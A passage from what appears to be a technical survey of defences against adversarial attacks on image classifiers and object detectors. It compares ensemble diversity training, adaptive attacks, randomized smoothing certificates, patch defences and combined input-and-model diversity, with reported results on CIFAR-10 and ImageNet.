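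The difficulty of attacking several object detectors at once depends on the rule that combines their outputs. Under the affirmative rule, which accepts an object if any detector reports it, an attacker must fool every detector to hide a stop sign but only one to make a false sign appear. The unanimous rule reverses this, so neither rule makes both attacks hard.

Let B be the set of altered images within the attacker's limits, and let E₁ and E₂ be the sets of images that two networks get wrong. A transferred attack finds an image in B that lies in E₁, and it works on the second network only if the image also lies in E₂. A direct attack searches B for an image that lies in both E₁ and E₂. Training can make such images rare, which protects well against transferred attacks, but a direct attacker needs to find only one of them to succeed.

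### Training models to differ

Making networks err on different ordinary images would lower accuracy, because modern networks classify most of those images correctly. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, instead made the networks differ in how they distribute probability among the wrong labels (the "non-maximal predictions"). Suppose an attack lowers the probability of "stop" to 0.4 in each of three networks. If all three assign the other 0.6 to "no entry", the ensemble's average prediction is "no entry". If each assigns it to a different label, those labels average only 0.2 each, and "stop" still has the highest average.

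A method called ADP removes the true label from each network's output, scales the remaining probabilities to a vector of length 1 and measures the squared volume that the vectors span. For two networks this is 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 0 if the networks favour the same wrong labels in the same proportions, and 1 if they favour entirely different ones. Training rewards a large volume. It also rewards uncertainty in the averaged output, because otherwise the networks could give the true label all the probability and leave none for the wrong labels.

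With three small networks on CIFAR-10, ADP raised reported accuracy under a direct attack from 23.4% to 48.4%. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.01 of its range, about a third of the usual 8/255. Accuracy on clean images also rose slightly. But ADP only shapes the networks' outputs on training images, so it does not prevent an attacker from finding an altered image on which all three favour the same wrong label.

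Kariyappa and Qureshi tried to make members respond to different alterations. For each pair of networks, they calculated the cosine similarity between the gradients of their losses, which is 1 if the same small change harms both networks most and 0 if the two directions are at right angles. Their training penalty is

log Σ exp(c_ab),

where c_ab is the similarity for networks a and b and the sum covers all pairs. The largest similarities dominate the sum, so training works hardest on the most similar pairs.

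This raised the accuracy of five ResNet-20s from 8.6% to 50.0% under the strongest transferred attack, which changed each pixel by up to 0.03. Accuracy on clean images fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. Kariyappa and Qureshi did not claim protection against direct attacks, and a geometric argument suggests there would be little. If N gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other, a small step along their average raises each network's loss by 1/√N times as much as an equally long step aimed at that network alone, or 45% as much for five networks. An attacker could roughly make up the difference by moving 2.2 times as far, which may still be a small change because ordinary networks often fail after very small ones.

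*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that attacks may transfer between networks because networks trained on the same data tend to learn some of the same fragile patterns. These patterns help predict the label, but they mean nothing to people and small changes easily disturb them.

DVERGE is designed to give each network in an ensemble different fragile patterns. For example, it slightly alters a picture of a speed limit sign until one of network A's inner layers responds as it would to a stop sign. People still see a speed limit sign, so the alteration isolates what A mistakes for "stop". The method then trains the other networks to label this picture "speed limit" and repeats the process with each network in A's role.

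Adversarial training would make A correct its own mistake. DVERGE lets A keep the fragile pattern as long as the others don't share it, so it loses less accuracy on clean images. Yang and colleagues report that attacks almost stopped transferring between members. But they designed DVERGE for transferred attacks, and they recommend adding adversarial training to protect against direct ones.

*TRS* (2021) showed that separating gradients is not enough. A gradient describes only very small changes, and two networks with perpendicular gradients at one image may have similar weaknesses a short distance away. Suppose network G's gradient can change by at most β per unit of distance. If an attacker moves a distance ε in a direction perpendicular to G's gradient, G's loss can rise by at most

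βε²/2.

When β is large, this limit is too loose to be useful, so TRS trains its members to have both dissimilar gradients and a small β. The TRS paper reports that the method clearly outperformed six other ensembles under eight direct attacks.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found less consistent benefits with transferred attacks. Three ResNet-18s trained with TRS scored 30.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 30.3% for three ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100 they did worse, scoring 12.3% compared with 15.2%. With another network design, TRS raised the score from 26.7% to 31.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.5% to 23.2% on CIFAR-100. The study used TRS's default settings, so tuning might have improved the results.

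### What stronger attacks found

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) retested three ensemble defences on CIFAR-10, using attacks with full access to the networks. Limits on how much an attack may change each pixel are given as fractions of the pixel range, so 0.031 is about 8/255.

| Ensemble | Limit | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
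| ADP | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixed numerical precision | 0.031 | 13.5% (at a limit of 0.1) | 1.5% |

The testers broke ADP without any new insight into the defence. Pang and colleagues had stopped their attack after ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%. Starting the attack from three random points per image lowered it to 7%. The testers then switched to an attack that starts from a heavily altered, misclassified image and moves back towards the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack a few times lowered it to zero.

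In the original results, ADP scored 31.0% under one attack with a limit of 0.02, while an adversarially trained ensemble scored 27.8%. This was a warning sign, because it would be surprising if networks that had never trained on attacks were really more robust.

The error-correcting ensemble gives each label a string of ones and zeros and trains each network to predict one digit of it. The system returns the label whose string is closest to the networks' outputs. Since each network learns a different grouping of the labels, an attack on one should transfer less easily to the others. But the ensemble reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy when attackers could change every pixel by half its range, which is enough to turn any picture plain grey. The attack had evidently failed for numerical reasons. With changes limited to 0.031 of the pixel range, removing some unstable calculations brought accuracy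 below 20%, and a more thorough search brought it below 5%.

The mixed-precision ensemble takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers at different levels of precision. The testers attacked the average of the three outputs. They had expected to need an attack better suited to a vote, but 100 steps of this one were enough.

They concluded that ensembles of weak defences still appear weak, as He and colleagues had argued in 2017. The 2017 study tested three defences that each combined weaker ones, including a pair of input transformations and a group of specialised networks. An attacker who knew the defence could beat each of the three with small changes to the input.

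*ATHENA* (2020) argues the opposite, that a robust defence needs a diverse set of weak ones. Its developers drew random ensembles of two to 14 members from a library of 22 weak defences. Under one attack, the error rate of the worst ensemble fell from 50% to 26%, so diversity can help against a given attack. However, an attacker who knows the ensemble can design a new attack against it.

### Choosing a model at random

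A system could also pick one network at random for each image, so that an attacker cannot know which one to fool. Suppose an attacker can fool either of two networks, but no single alteration fools both. The attack always works against one fixed network, but only half the time against a random choice between the two. With ten networks, and no alteration that fools more than one, it would work 10% of the time. If one alteration fools all the networks, choosing at random does not lower the attack's success rate.

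Pinot and colleagues (2020) proved that, under mild conditions, for any fixed classifier there is a randomised one that does better. They also built a randomised ensemble that appeared considerably more robust than adversarial training alone.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) questioned such results. The usual attack follows the average gradient of the members. If two networks have opposite gradients, the average is zero and the attack stalls, even though it could easily have fooled either network alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag instead attacked the members one at a time, keeping each change that raised the expected error rate. Under this attack, randomised ensembles were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network.

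Pinot and colleagues' proof still stands, because it establishes that a better randomised classifier exists, not that a particular training method will find it. In practice, as with other ensembles, the difficulty is finding members whose weaknesses do not overlap.

Random choice also works poorly for a car because, as with a random purifier, each new frame gives an altered sign another chance to fool the car.

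### Robust members can share weaknesses

One way to strengthen an ensemble is to make each member more robust, but this can make attacks transfer more often between members. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found this when they capped how much each layer of a network could amplify a change, which limited how much a small change in the input could alter the output.

They offer a partial explanation. If no small change to an image can raise either network's loss by much, the two losses on an attacked image must stay close together. But the losses would also stay close if the attack fooled neither network, so the evidence for increased transfer comes mainly from their experiments.

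Their remedy, LOTOS, also trains corresponding layers of different members to amplify different changes. A change that has a strong effect inside one member should then have a weak effect inside the others. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under transferred attacks.

| Training | One network | Three networks | Nine networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Limited amplification | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
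| LOTOS | – | 32.2% | 45.1% |

One network with limited amplification did better than nine ordinary ones and took about a ninth of the computation to run. Extra members became worthwhile only when training made them differ, and the benefit varies. In another test with three ResNet-18s, LOTOS scored 36.3%, only 1.1 percentage points more than limited amplification alone. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) calls limited amplification a "double-edged sword" for ensembles.

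Adversarially trained networks also seem to share weaknesses. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (*Defense That Attacks*, 2025) designed attacks against four network designs and tested them on eight larger networks, changing pixel values in ImageNet photographs by up to 16/255. They used both ordinary and adversarially trained versions of each network. The table shows the networks' average accuracy under attack.

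| Attack made on | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained networks resisted attacks developed on ordinary networks fairly well but had little protection against attacks developed on each other. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads networks to rely on similar features. This is a problem for ensembles of such networks and for how researchers test ensembles. A test that uses only ordinary networks as substitutes could greatly overstate robustness to transferred attacks.

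Changes to ordinary training settings can involve a similar trade-off. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) compared transferred attacks with query attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly sends altered images to the system and uses its answers to improve them. A lower learning rate, which means smaller weight adjustments at each training step, improved robustness to transferred attacks by up to 64%, while a higher one improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%. Both effects appeared in ensembles as well as single networks.

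Zimmer and Karame attribute this to smoothness. A higher learning rate tends to produce networks whose gradients change slowly. An attacker has to alter an image more to fool such a network, but attacks made on other smooth networks transfer to it more easily. Their mathematical limit on transfer does not establish this by itself, because a less smooth target has a higher limit if the similarity between the two networks' gradients stays fixed. The explanation therefore holds only if less smooth networks also have less similar gradients, which Zimmer and Karame's measurements support.

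They also searched for settings that improve robustness to both kinds of attack and found some good compromises. Models trained and run across several machines benefited most.

### Ensembles of student networks

*E-SMAD* (Naseem, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained three student networks to imitate one teacher. Each student learned from its own softened version of the teacher's probabilities, with the wrong labels softened differently for each student. The system averages the students' raw scores.

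The tests on CIFAR-10 used direct attacks with a limit of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. The table shows the attacks' success rates, so lower is better.

| Attack | Teacher | Average student | Three students combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 90.8% | 36.4% | 34.9% |
| Ten steps from the original image (BIM) | 99.5% | 41.8% | 40.5% |
| Ten steps from a random start (PGD) | 99.5% | 87.8% | 88.7% |
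| Search for the smallest change that works (C&W) | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from how the student models were trained. Combining them lowered the attacker's success rate by less than two percentage points under the two weakest attacks and did not help under the others.

Even the students' individual improvement may be smaller than it appears. BIM and PGD differ only in their starting point, yet PGD succeeded more than twice as often. This suggests that the students' gradients are hidden near the original image, as they were in earlier defences based on softened outputs. More steps or more random starts would probably raise PGD's success rate further.

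The ensemble did much better on handwritten digits, where PGD succeeded only 1.9% of the time, but C&W still succeeded 30.9%. In the same CIFAR-10 comparison, PGD succeeded every time against ADP and against Kariyappa and Qureshi's method, though their method was designed only for transferred attacks.

### Several networks or one robust network

Adversarial training has withstood direct attack much better than diversity training. With changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the single adversarially trained networks described earlier kept between 45% and 75% accuracy, while the error-correcting and mixed-precision ensembles kept less than 5%. Adversarial training can take longer than training three ordinary networks, but the resulting network needs only one pass per image, so it takes less computation to run than an ensemble if it is the same size as one member. The most robust networks are much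 larger, which makes the computation needed to run them harder to compare.

Training on attacks also did better than separating the models' gradients in Kariyappa and Qureshi's tests of transferred attacks, where every system had five ResNet-20s and so needed the same computation to run. Under the strongest attack, separating the gradients gave 50.0% accuracy, training on adversarial examples made for another, fixed network gave 65.9%, and doing both gave 71.3%.

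Diversity training may therefore be more useful alongside adversarial training than in place of it. Pang and colleagues found that adding ADP to an adversarially trained ensemble raised its accuracy from 32.8% to 36.2% under a direct attack with a limit of 0.02. But they used the same ten-step attack that had made ADP alone look robust, so a stronger attack might erase this gain too.

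## What can be proved about noisy copies and about several models?

Robust accuracy measured with one attack can fall when someone finds a better attack, as happened to purifiers and to ensembles trained to differ. Some defences come with a proof that, for a given image, no change below a stated size, from any known or future attack, can alter the system's answer. The best-known of these defences relies on input diversity, and researchers have since added model ensembles to it.

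### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analyses a version that makes many copies of an image x and adds a different random number to every pixel value in every copy. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The new classifier g returns the label that f gives to the most copies.

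In the proof, the size of a change to the image is its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could turn one value from black to white, or alter 1,000 values by about 8/255 each.

Suppose f answers "stop" with probability at least p on a noisy copy of x, where p is more than one half. Then g answers "stop" for every image within a distance

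R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.90 gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and p = 0.95 gives 0.5 × 1.64 = 0.82. At p = 0.5 the radius is zero.

To see where the formula comes from, picture the noisy copies as a cloud of points around x. An attacker who adds a change δ moves the whole cloud by the length of δ, but the old and new clouds still overlap. The attack does most damage if all the points that f gets wrong lie beyond a flat boundary on the side towards which the cloud moves. Even then, the probability of "stop" falls only to

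Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ).

With p = 0.90 and σ = 0.5, an attack of length 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the copies correct. This lower bound falls to 50% at a length of 0.64, which is R.

This calculation assumes the worst possible classifier with that value of p and the worst direction of attack, so an attacker can't do better even by knowing the network's weights, the noise level and the whole procedure. Hidden gradients don't affect the result either, because the proof doesn't depend on a search for attacks. But the software has to draw its noise after the image arrives, so that the attacker can't tailor a change to those draws.

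The proof guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a radius of at least a given length.

### How many copies the proof needs

The software has to estimate p because it can't run f on every possible noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on its probability, with 99.9% confidence. Even if all n copies agree, this bound is only 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, the largest provable radius is therefore 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.23 with 1,000 and 1.91 with 100,000.

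Certifying one ImageNet photograph with a ResNet-50 took 110 seconds. Classifying it without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the software gave no answer on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it gave no answer on 1%. An attacker can also prevent an answer by pushing the vote close to a tie, even inside the certified radius.

*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that smoothing is unsuitable where a guarantee has to be absolute, because a small chance of a false certificate remains, typically below 0.1%. It develops an alternative that limits how much a change in the input can change the network's output, which gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on chance.

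### What several models add

The proof holds for any f, so f can itself be a model ensemble. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the certificate depends on the classifier only through its label probabilities under noise. Using several models therefore helps if it raises p.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, explain why they should. Suppose a network chooses between two labels, and its score for "stop" exceeds the other score by a margin that varies from copy to copy, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the margins follow a bell curve, 84% are positive, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.50. Averaging ten such networks whose margins have a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance to 55%, by the earlier formula for averaged scores, and the standard deviation to 0.74. The probability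 of "stop" rises to 91% and the radius to 0.67.

Adding more noisy copies can't do this for a single network, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the network's 84%. On an image that the networks tend to get wrong, averaging makes the wrong label win more often.

Horváth and colleagues compared the two uses of computation directly on CIFAR-10. The table shows certified accuracy in percent at σ = 0.5 for networks trained on noisy images. The methods in the last two rows need the same number of passes.

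| System | Noisy copies | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 100,000 | 65.8 | 42.2 | 22.0 | 10.8 | 0 |
| One network | 1,000,000 | 65.8 | 42.2 | 22.4 | 11.0 | 3.8 |
| Ten networks | 100,000 | 69.0 | 49.8 | 29.8 | 15.0 | 0 |

Giving the single network ten times as many copies barely helped, except at a radius of 2.0, which no system can certify with 100,000 copies. The ensemble gained up to 7.6 percentage points with the same computation. On ImageNet with σ = 1, three networks certified 28.6% of images at a radius of 2.0, compared with 24.6% for one network with three times as many copies.

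The advantage was smaller for networks also trained to give consistent answers under noise, probably because averaging had less variance to remove. At a radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, ten of these networks certified 38.6% of images, and a single one with a million noisy copies certified 36.4%. The average certified radius was nearly the same, at 0.756 for the ten and 0.752 for the one.

Certifying a CIFAR-10 image on one graphics processor took 30 seconds with one network and about five minutes with ten. Horváth and colleagues reduced this time by starting with 100 noisy copies and drawing more only if the result was unclear, and by skipping the last five networks when the first five agreed. With a target radius fixed in advance, certification became 10 to 67 times faster in their main CIFAR-10 tests. Three to five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles.

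### Training the certified models to differ

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, asked which ensembles gain most. Let A be the average margin between "stop" and another label across the networks, and G the average gradient of those margins. If the gradient of each label's probability changes by at most β per unit of distance, the ensemble resists every change shorter than r whenever

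|G| ≤ A/r − βr

holds for every other label. Large margins help, and so do gradients that point in different directions, because they partly cancel in the average. Smoothing keeps β below a known limit, which ordinary networks lack.

Yang and colleagues added two penalties to training, one for margin gradients that reinforce each other and one for small margins. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.5, a single adversarially trained network certified 21.9% of images, three averaged networks certified 24.2%, and three trained with the penalties certified 30.3%. They report that plain averaging usually adds less than 2 percentage points, although it added 6.2 in one of their CIFAR-10 tests.

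On ImageNet, the penalties raised certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 from 28.2% to 30.4% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 55.2% to 49.8%.

### Combining certificates

Yang and colleagues combined the networks first and then smoothed the result, so one proof covers the whole system. Combining networks that each have their own certificate is riskier. A cascade, for example, tries its networks in a fixed order and returns the first answer that a network can certify. This check looks like the perfect acceptance test that the retry block needed.

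Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, showed that the cascade's own certificate can be false. Suppose the first network cannot certify its answer for an image, and the second certifies "stop". The first network may certify "speed limit 45" for a slightly altered version of the image, and the cascade then returns that label, although neither network's certificate was wrong. In their tests on digits and CIFAR-10, an attack designed for this flaw reduced one cascade's accuracy to 11%, although its supposed certified accuracy was 97%.

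A majority vote can keep the guarantee. If more than half of the networks certify "stop" for an image, those networks also output "stop" for every image within the radius, so the result of the vote stays the same. But this requires more than half of the networks to be robust on the same image, so Mangal and colleagues conclude that a voting ensemble needs a balance between diversity and similarity.

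### Removing the noise before classifying

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put a denoising network in front of an existing classifier, so the classifier needs no training on noisy images. In the proof, f is the denoiser and classifier together, so the proof holds even if an attacker can mislead the denoiser. DiffPure also adds noise and then removes it, but it has no such proof.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. They ran it only once per copy because repeated denoising tended to add details that changed what the image showed. The table gives each method's best certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, at each radius.

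| System | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 (Cohen and colleagues) | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| Three ResNet-50s (Horváth and colleagues) | 57.0 | 44.6 | 38.4 | 28.6 | 21.2 |
| Three ResNet-50s trained to differ (Yang and colleagues) | 46.8 | 44.4 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| One denoiser and one large classifier (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

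A single classifier with a good denoiser clearly beat both ensembles at small radii and about matched them at 1.5 and 2.0. It did worse than both at 3.0, where there was so much noise that the denoiser sometimes generated a different object.

The comparison is uneven in the denoiser's favour, because the denoiser had 552 million weights and its classifier had another 305 million and had trained on extra data. Three ResNet-50s together have about 77 million weights. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues also tested a denoiser and a classifier trained only on that dataset. This pair certified 63.8% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 60.4% for Horváth and colleagues' ten networks, so extra data does not fully explain the denoiser's advantage. But the pair still had about five times as many weights as the ten networks combined.

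The method is also slow. At the reported speed of 825 CIFAR-10 images per second on a data-centre processor, processing 100,000 copies takes about two minutes.

Horváth and colleagues combined the two approaches by putting four separately trained denoisers in front of one ordinary classifier and averaging the results. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 rose from 36.8% with the best denoiser to 45.8% with all four. The classifier therefore doesn't need to vary, although the denoisers are also neural networks that need training. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) went further in reusing existing models, and made CLIP-based classifiers provably more robust without any training data.

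### Masks against stickers

Smoothing offers little protection against stickers, because changing just 100 pixel values from black to white makes a change of length 10, far beyond any radius in the table. *PatchCleanser* (2021) gives a different guarantee, against an attacker who can change pixels arbitrarily but only inside one patch of limited size. It runs a single classifier on copies of the image with different areas masked.

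At least one mask must cover the whole patch, wherever it is. If patches are up to p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide, according to *PatchCURE* (2023). For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, 36 masks are enough if they start 33 pixels apart and are 64 pixels wide.

The software classifies all 36 masked copies and returns their label if they agree. If they disagree, it takes each copy with a minority label and adds every mask to it in turn, as a second mask. If a copy keeps its minority label under every second mask, the software returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

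Suppose the classifier would recognise the clean stop sign under any two of the masks, and an attacker adds a patch that makes it label most of the masked copies "speed limit 45". One mask covers the patch, so the classifier still labels that copy "stop", whichever second mask is added, and the software returns "stop". If "speed limit 45" is the minority label instead, the software rejects it, because one of the second masks covers the patch and changes the label to "stop".

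Checking this condition for a test image takes 666 passes, 36 with one mask and 630 with two. At run time, an image on which all the copies agree needs only 36. *PatchCURE* can reduce the computation by masking a network's internal features instead of the image. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) keeps the masking procedure but trains the classifier for it in a different way. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, still ranked *PatchCleanser* the best defence for single-label images.

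The guarantee doesn't hold if the patch is larger than the developers assumed, or if there are several separate stickers, like those on the altered stop sign from 2017, that a single mask can't cover. A distant stop sign may also be so small that a mask hides it completely, and then the classifier can't meet the condition.

### Changes too large to certify

The radii certified by smoothing are small compared with the attacks in earlier tests. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel colour image by 8/255 gives a change of length 12.2, about four times the largest radius in the ImageNet table. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, the same attack has a length of 1.74. Yang and colleagues' best ensemble certified 24.1% of images at about that radius. Adversarially trained single networks kept 45% to 75% accuracy in tests with attacks of this size, but those results come without a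 guarantee.

Natural changes such as snow or fog are usually larger still, because they alter much of the image at once. Researchers have extended smoothing to rotations and translations of the image, as Horváth and colleagues note, but developers can describe those changes mathematically in advance. A certificate also can't show that the network has misunderstood the scene. If a network trained without snow reads a snowy stop sign as "speed limit 45" on at least 95% of noisy copies, smoothing with σ = 0.5 certifies "speed limit 45" with a radius of 0.82.

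## What is gained by combining the two, and what does each cost to run?

A system that already runs several models can give each one its own version of the image without adding passes. In theory, using two models on two inputs is usually more reliable than varying only the models or only the inputs, and smoothing also works better when applied to an ensemble. Ashukha and colleagues' large ensembles improved when each network received its own crop. The most direct test of both kinds of diversity against an attacker used stop signs with printed patches.

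### Scrambled images and generated detectors

AdROD, the system that Wu and colleagues developed, protects an object detector against patches designed to hide an object. It uses a hypernetwork, which is a network that produces weights for another network. The hypernetwork turns a random vector into a small update to the weights Θ of an ordinary detector:

Θ′ = Θ + BA,

where B has only four columns and A only four rows, so the update takes few numbers to describe. AdROD generates ten new detectors for every frame, and an attacker can't know in advance which ones the car will use.

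The same random vector also determines how the software scrambles the image for that detector. The software divides the image into 4-by-4-pixel blocks and rearranges the pixels within each block, in a different order for each colour channel. During training, which uses only unattacked images, the hypernetwork learns to generate detectors that work on images scrambled with their own vectors. A penalty on similar weights makes the detectors differ more from each other.

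The table shows how often a patch defeated each system on photographs of stop signs, and each system's mAP on ordinary images. All the combined systems used the affirmative rule.

| System | Attack success | mAP without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 72.8% | 0.562 |
| Ordinary detector on scrambled images, no retraining | 83.4% | 0.132 |
| Generated detectors, no scrambling or weight penalty | 70.5% | 0.562 |
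| Generated detectors with weight penalty | 61.3% | 0.544 |
| Generated detectors with scrambling | 49.8% | 0.476 |
| Generated detectors with both | 19.5% | 0.424 |

The two measures are more effective together than their separate effects would predict. If each had removed the same fraction of successful attacks in combination as it did alone, the attack would have succeeded about 43% of the time, but the actual rate was less than half that.

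Wu and colleagues also trained a hypernetwork when they tested scrambling without the weight penalty, so the scrambled images went through generated detectors rather than one fixed model, and the result does not isolate the effect of input diversity. The only fixed detector that received scrambled images had not trained on them. Its mAP on ordinary images was just 0.132, so it would have missed many of the signs even without a patch. They did not test a single detector trained on scrambled images, which is the comparison needed to isolate the effect.

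The combination lowered mAP because the affirmative rule kept the false alarms of all ten detectors and scrambling made the detectors miss some real objects. Wu and colleagues changed the rule. They reasoned that a patch would not suppress every detector equally, so the detectors should disagree more about an attacked sign than about harmless background clutter. The new rule keeps all confident detections and only the ten doubtful ones on which the detectors disagree most. It then adds what the ordinary detector finds in the unscrambled image. This raised mAP to 0.541 and left attack success at 19.5%.

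Machida's systems withhold an answer when outputs disagree, whereas AdROD treats disagreement as evidence that someone may be hiding an object. This suits a task where the main danger is missing a sign, but it does not protect against an attacker who makes a false sign appear.

### Adaptive attacks and printed patches

Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew everything about AdROD except the random vectors it would draw. These attackers optimised a patch against the ordinary detector and a sample of generated ones. Their best patch succeeded 25.7% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a patch made without knowledge of the defence. An attack that also tried to get around the new rule by making the detectors agree did worse.

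The attack worked best when it used a sample of two generated detectors. With ten, its success rate fell to between 15% and 18%, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of fooling many detectors with one patch. But the patches made with ten detectors also fooled the ordinary detector only 22% to 33% of the time, although it was one of their targets and a simpler patch had fooled it 73% of the time. The search for an effective patch may therefore have stalled, as it did in early tests of BaRT and ADP, and a more efficient attack could do considerably better.

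In an outdoor test, a car started 20 metres from a stop sign with a printed patch and drove towards it. The patch hid the sign from the ordinary detector in every frame between eight and four metres. Against AdROD, the patch succeeded in 2.5% of frames over the whole approach. A vehicle security challenge run by a third party was harder, partly because a wide-angle camera made the sign look smaller. In that challenge, AdROD reduced the success rates of two patches from 75.9% to 31.0% and from 71.9% to 21.9%.

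A single detector adversarially trained on patched stop signs slightly outperformed AdROD against all four kinds of stop-sign patch, and it needed only one pass per image. However, patches on people defeated it 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 9% to 17% for AdROD. AdROD's extra passes are most useful against attacks that the developers did not train for.

### A different rendering for each network

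Combining input and model diversity can also help when nobody is attacking the system. In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) trained eight networks, each on a different rendering of the same images. One network received the original image, and the others received versions such as a greyscale copy, a blurred copy or a drawing of the edges. The renderings add no information to the original, but they force the networks to rely on different cues. A change in brightness, for example, has little effect on a drawing of the edges.

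For tasks such as estimating the depth of every pixel, each network outputs an estimate z and an uncertainty σ. The system weights each estimate by 1/σ²:

combined estimate = Σ(z/σ²) / Σ(1/σ²).

If one network estimates 10 metres with an uncertainty of 1, and another estimates 16 metres with an uncertainty of 2, the combined estimate is 11.2 metres, because the more certain estimate gets more weight. This weighting helps only if uncertainty rises when an estimate gets worse. Ordinary networks often remain confident on distorted images, so Yeo and colleagues trained their networks further to report high uncertainty on noisy and blurred images, then tested the networks on other distortions.

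The cross-domain ensemble made smaller errors than a deep ensemble with the same number of networks, and its lead grew as both ensembles got larger. The formula for averaged scores predicts this if different renderings lower the correlation between errors. The ensemble also beat a single network that received the original image and all the renderings at once. A single network can learn to depend on whichever rendering is most useful in training and neglect the rest.

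For classification, the ensemble simply averaged the probabilities. The table gives the error rate on ordinary ImageNet photographs and the scaled error score on ImageNet-C. Lower is better for both.

| System | Ordinary images | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 24.4% | 76.2 |
| Eight ResNet-50s, same image | 21.5% | 70.4 |
| Eight ResNet-50s, different renderings | 21.6% | 67.9 |

Using eight networks accounted for about 70% of the improvement on corrupted images, and the different renderings accounted for the rest. The renderings did not improve results on ordinary images. Varied training data was much more effective on corrupted images, where a single ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 53.6. However, the renderings were not designed to compete with that kind of training, and the two could be used together.

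The cross-domain ensemble was also harder to attack. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, the average depth error (multiplied by 100) was 8.4 for one network, 8.3 for a deep ensemble and 5.9 for the cross-domain ensemble. A network trained on the same attack had an error of only 2.4. The attack used only ten steps, the same number at which ADP had appeared robust, so a longer attack may remove the advantage over the deep ensemble.

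### Four resolutions and many layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to get most of an ensemble's robustness from one network. They make four copies of each image at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, and add noise and small random changes in position, contrast and colour. They then enlarge the copies to the same size and stack them, so the network processes all four in a single pass.

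The system also takes predictions from the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that an attack on the final layer usually leaves the intermediate layers' predictions intact. If an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, for example, most of the intermediate layers still predict "dog".

A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that one very confident layer can't dominate. It then subtracts each label's highest score across the layers from all of that label's scores. Finally, it uses the third-highest of each label's adjusted scores, which a single outlier can't determine.

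Against pixel changes of up to 8/255, the four resolutions alone had a reported robust accuracy of 41% on CIFAR-10. Adding the intermediate layers raised this to 53%, and combining three such networks raised it to 72%. On CIFAR-100, the full combination reached 48%, about five percentage points above the best adversarially trained network at the time, although none of the multi-resolution networks was trained on attacks.

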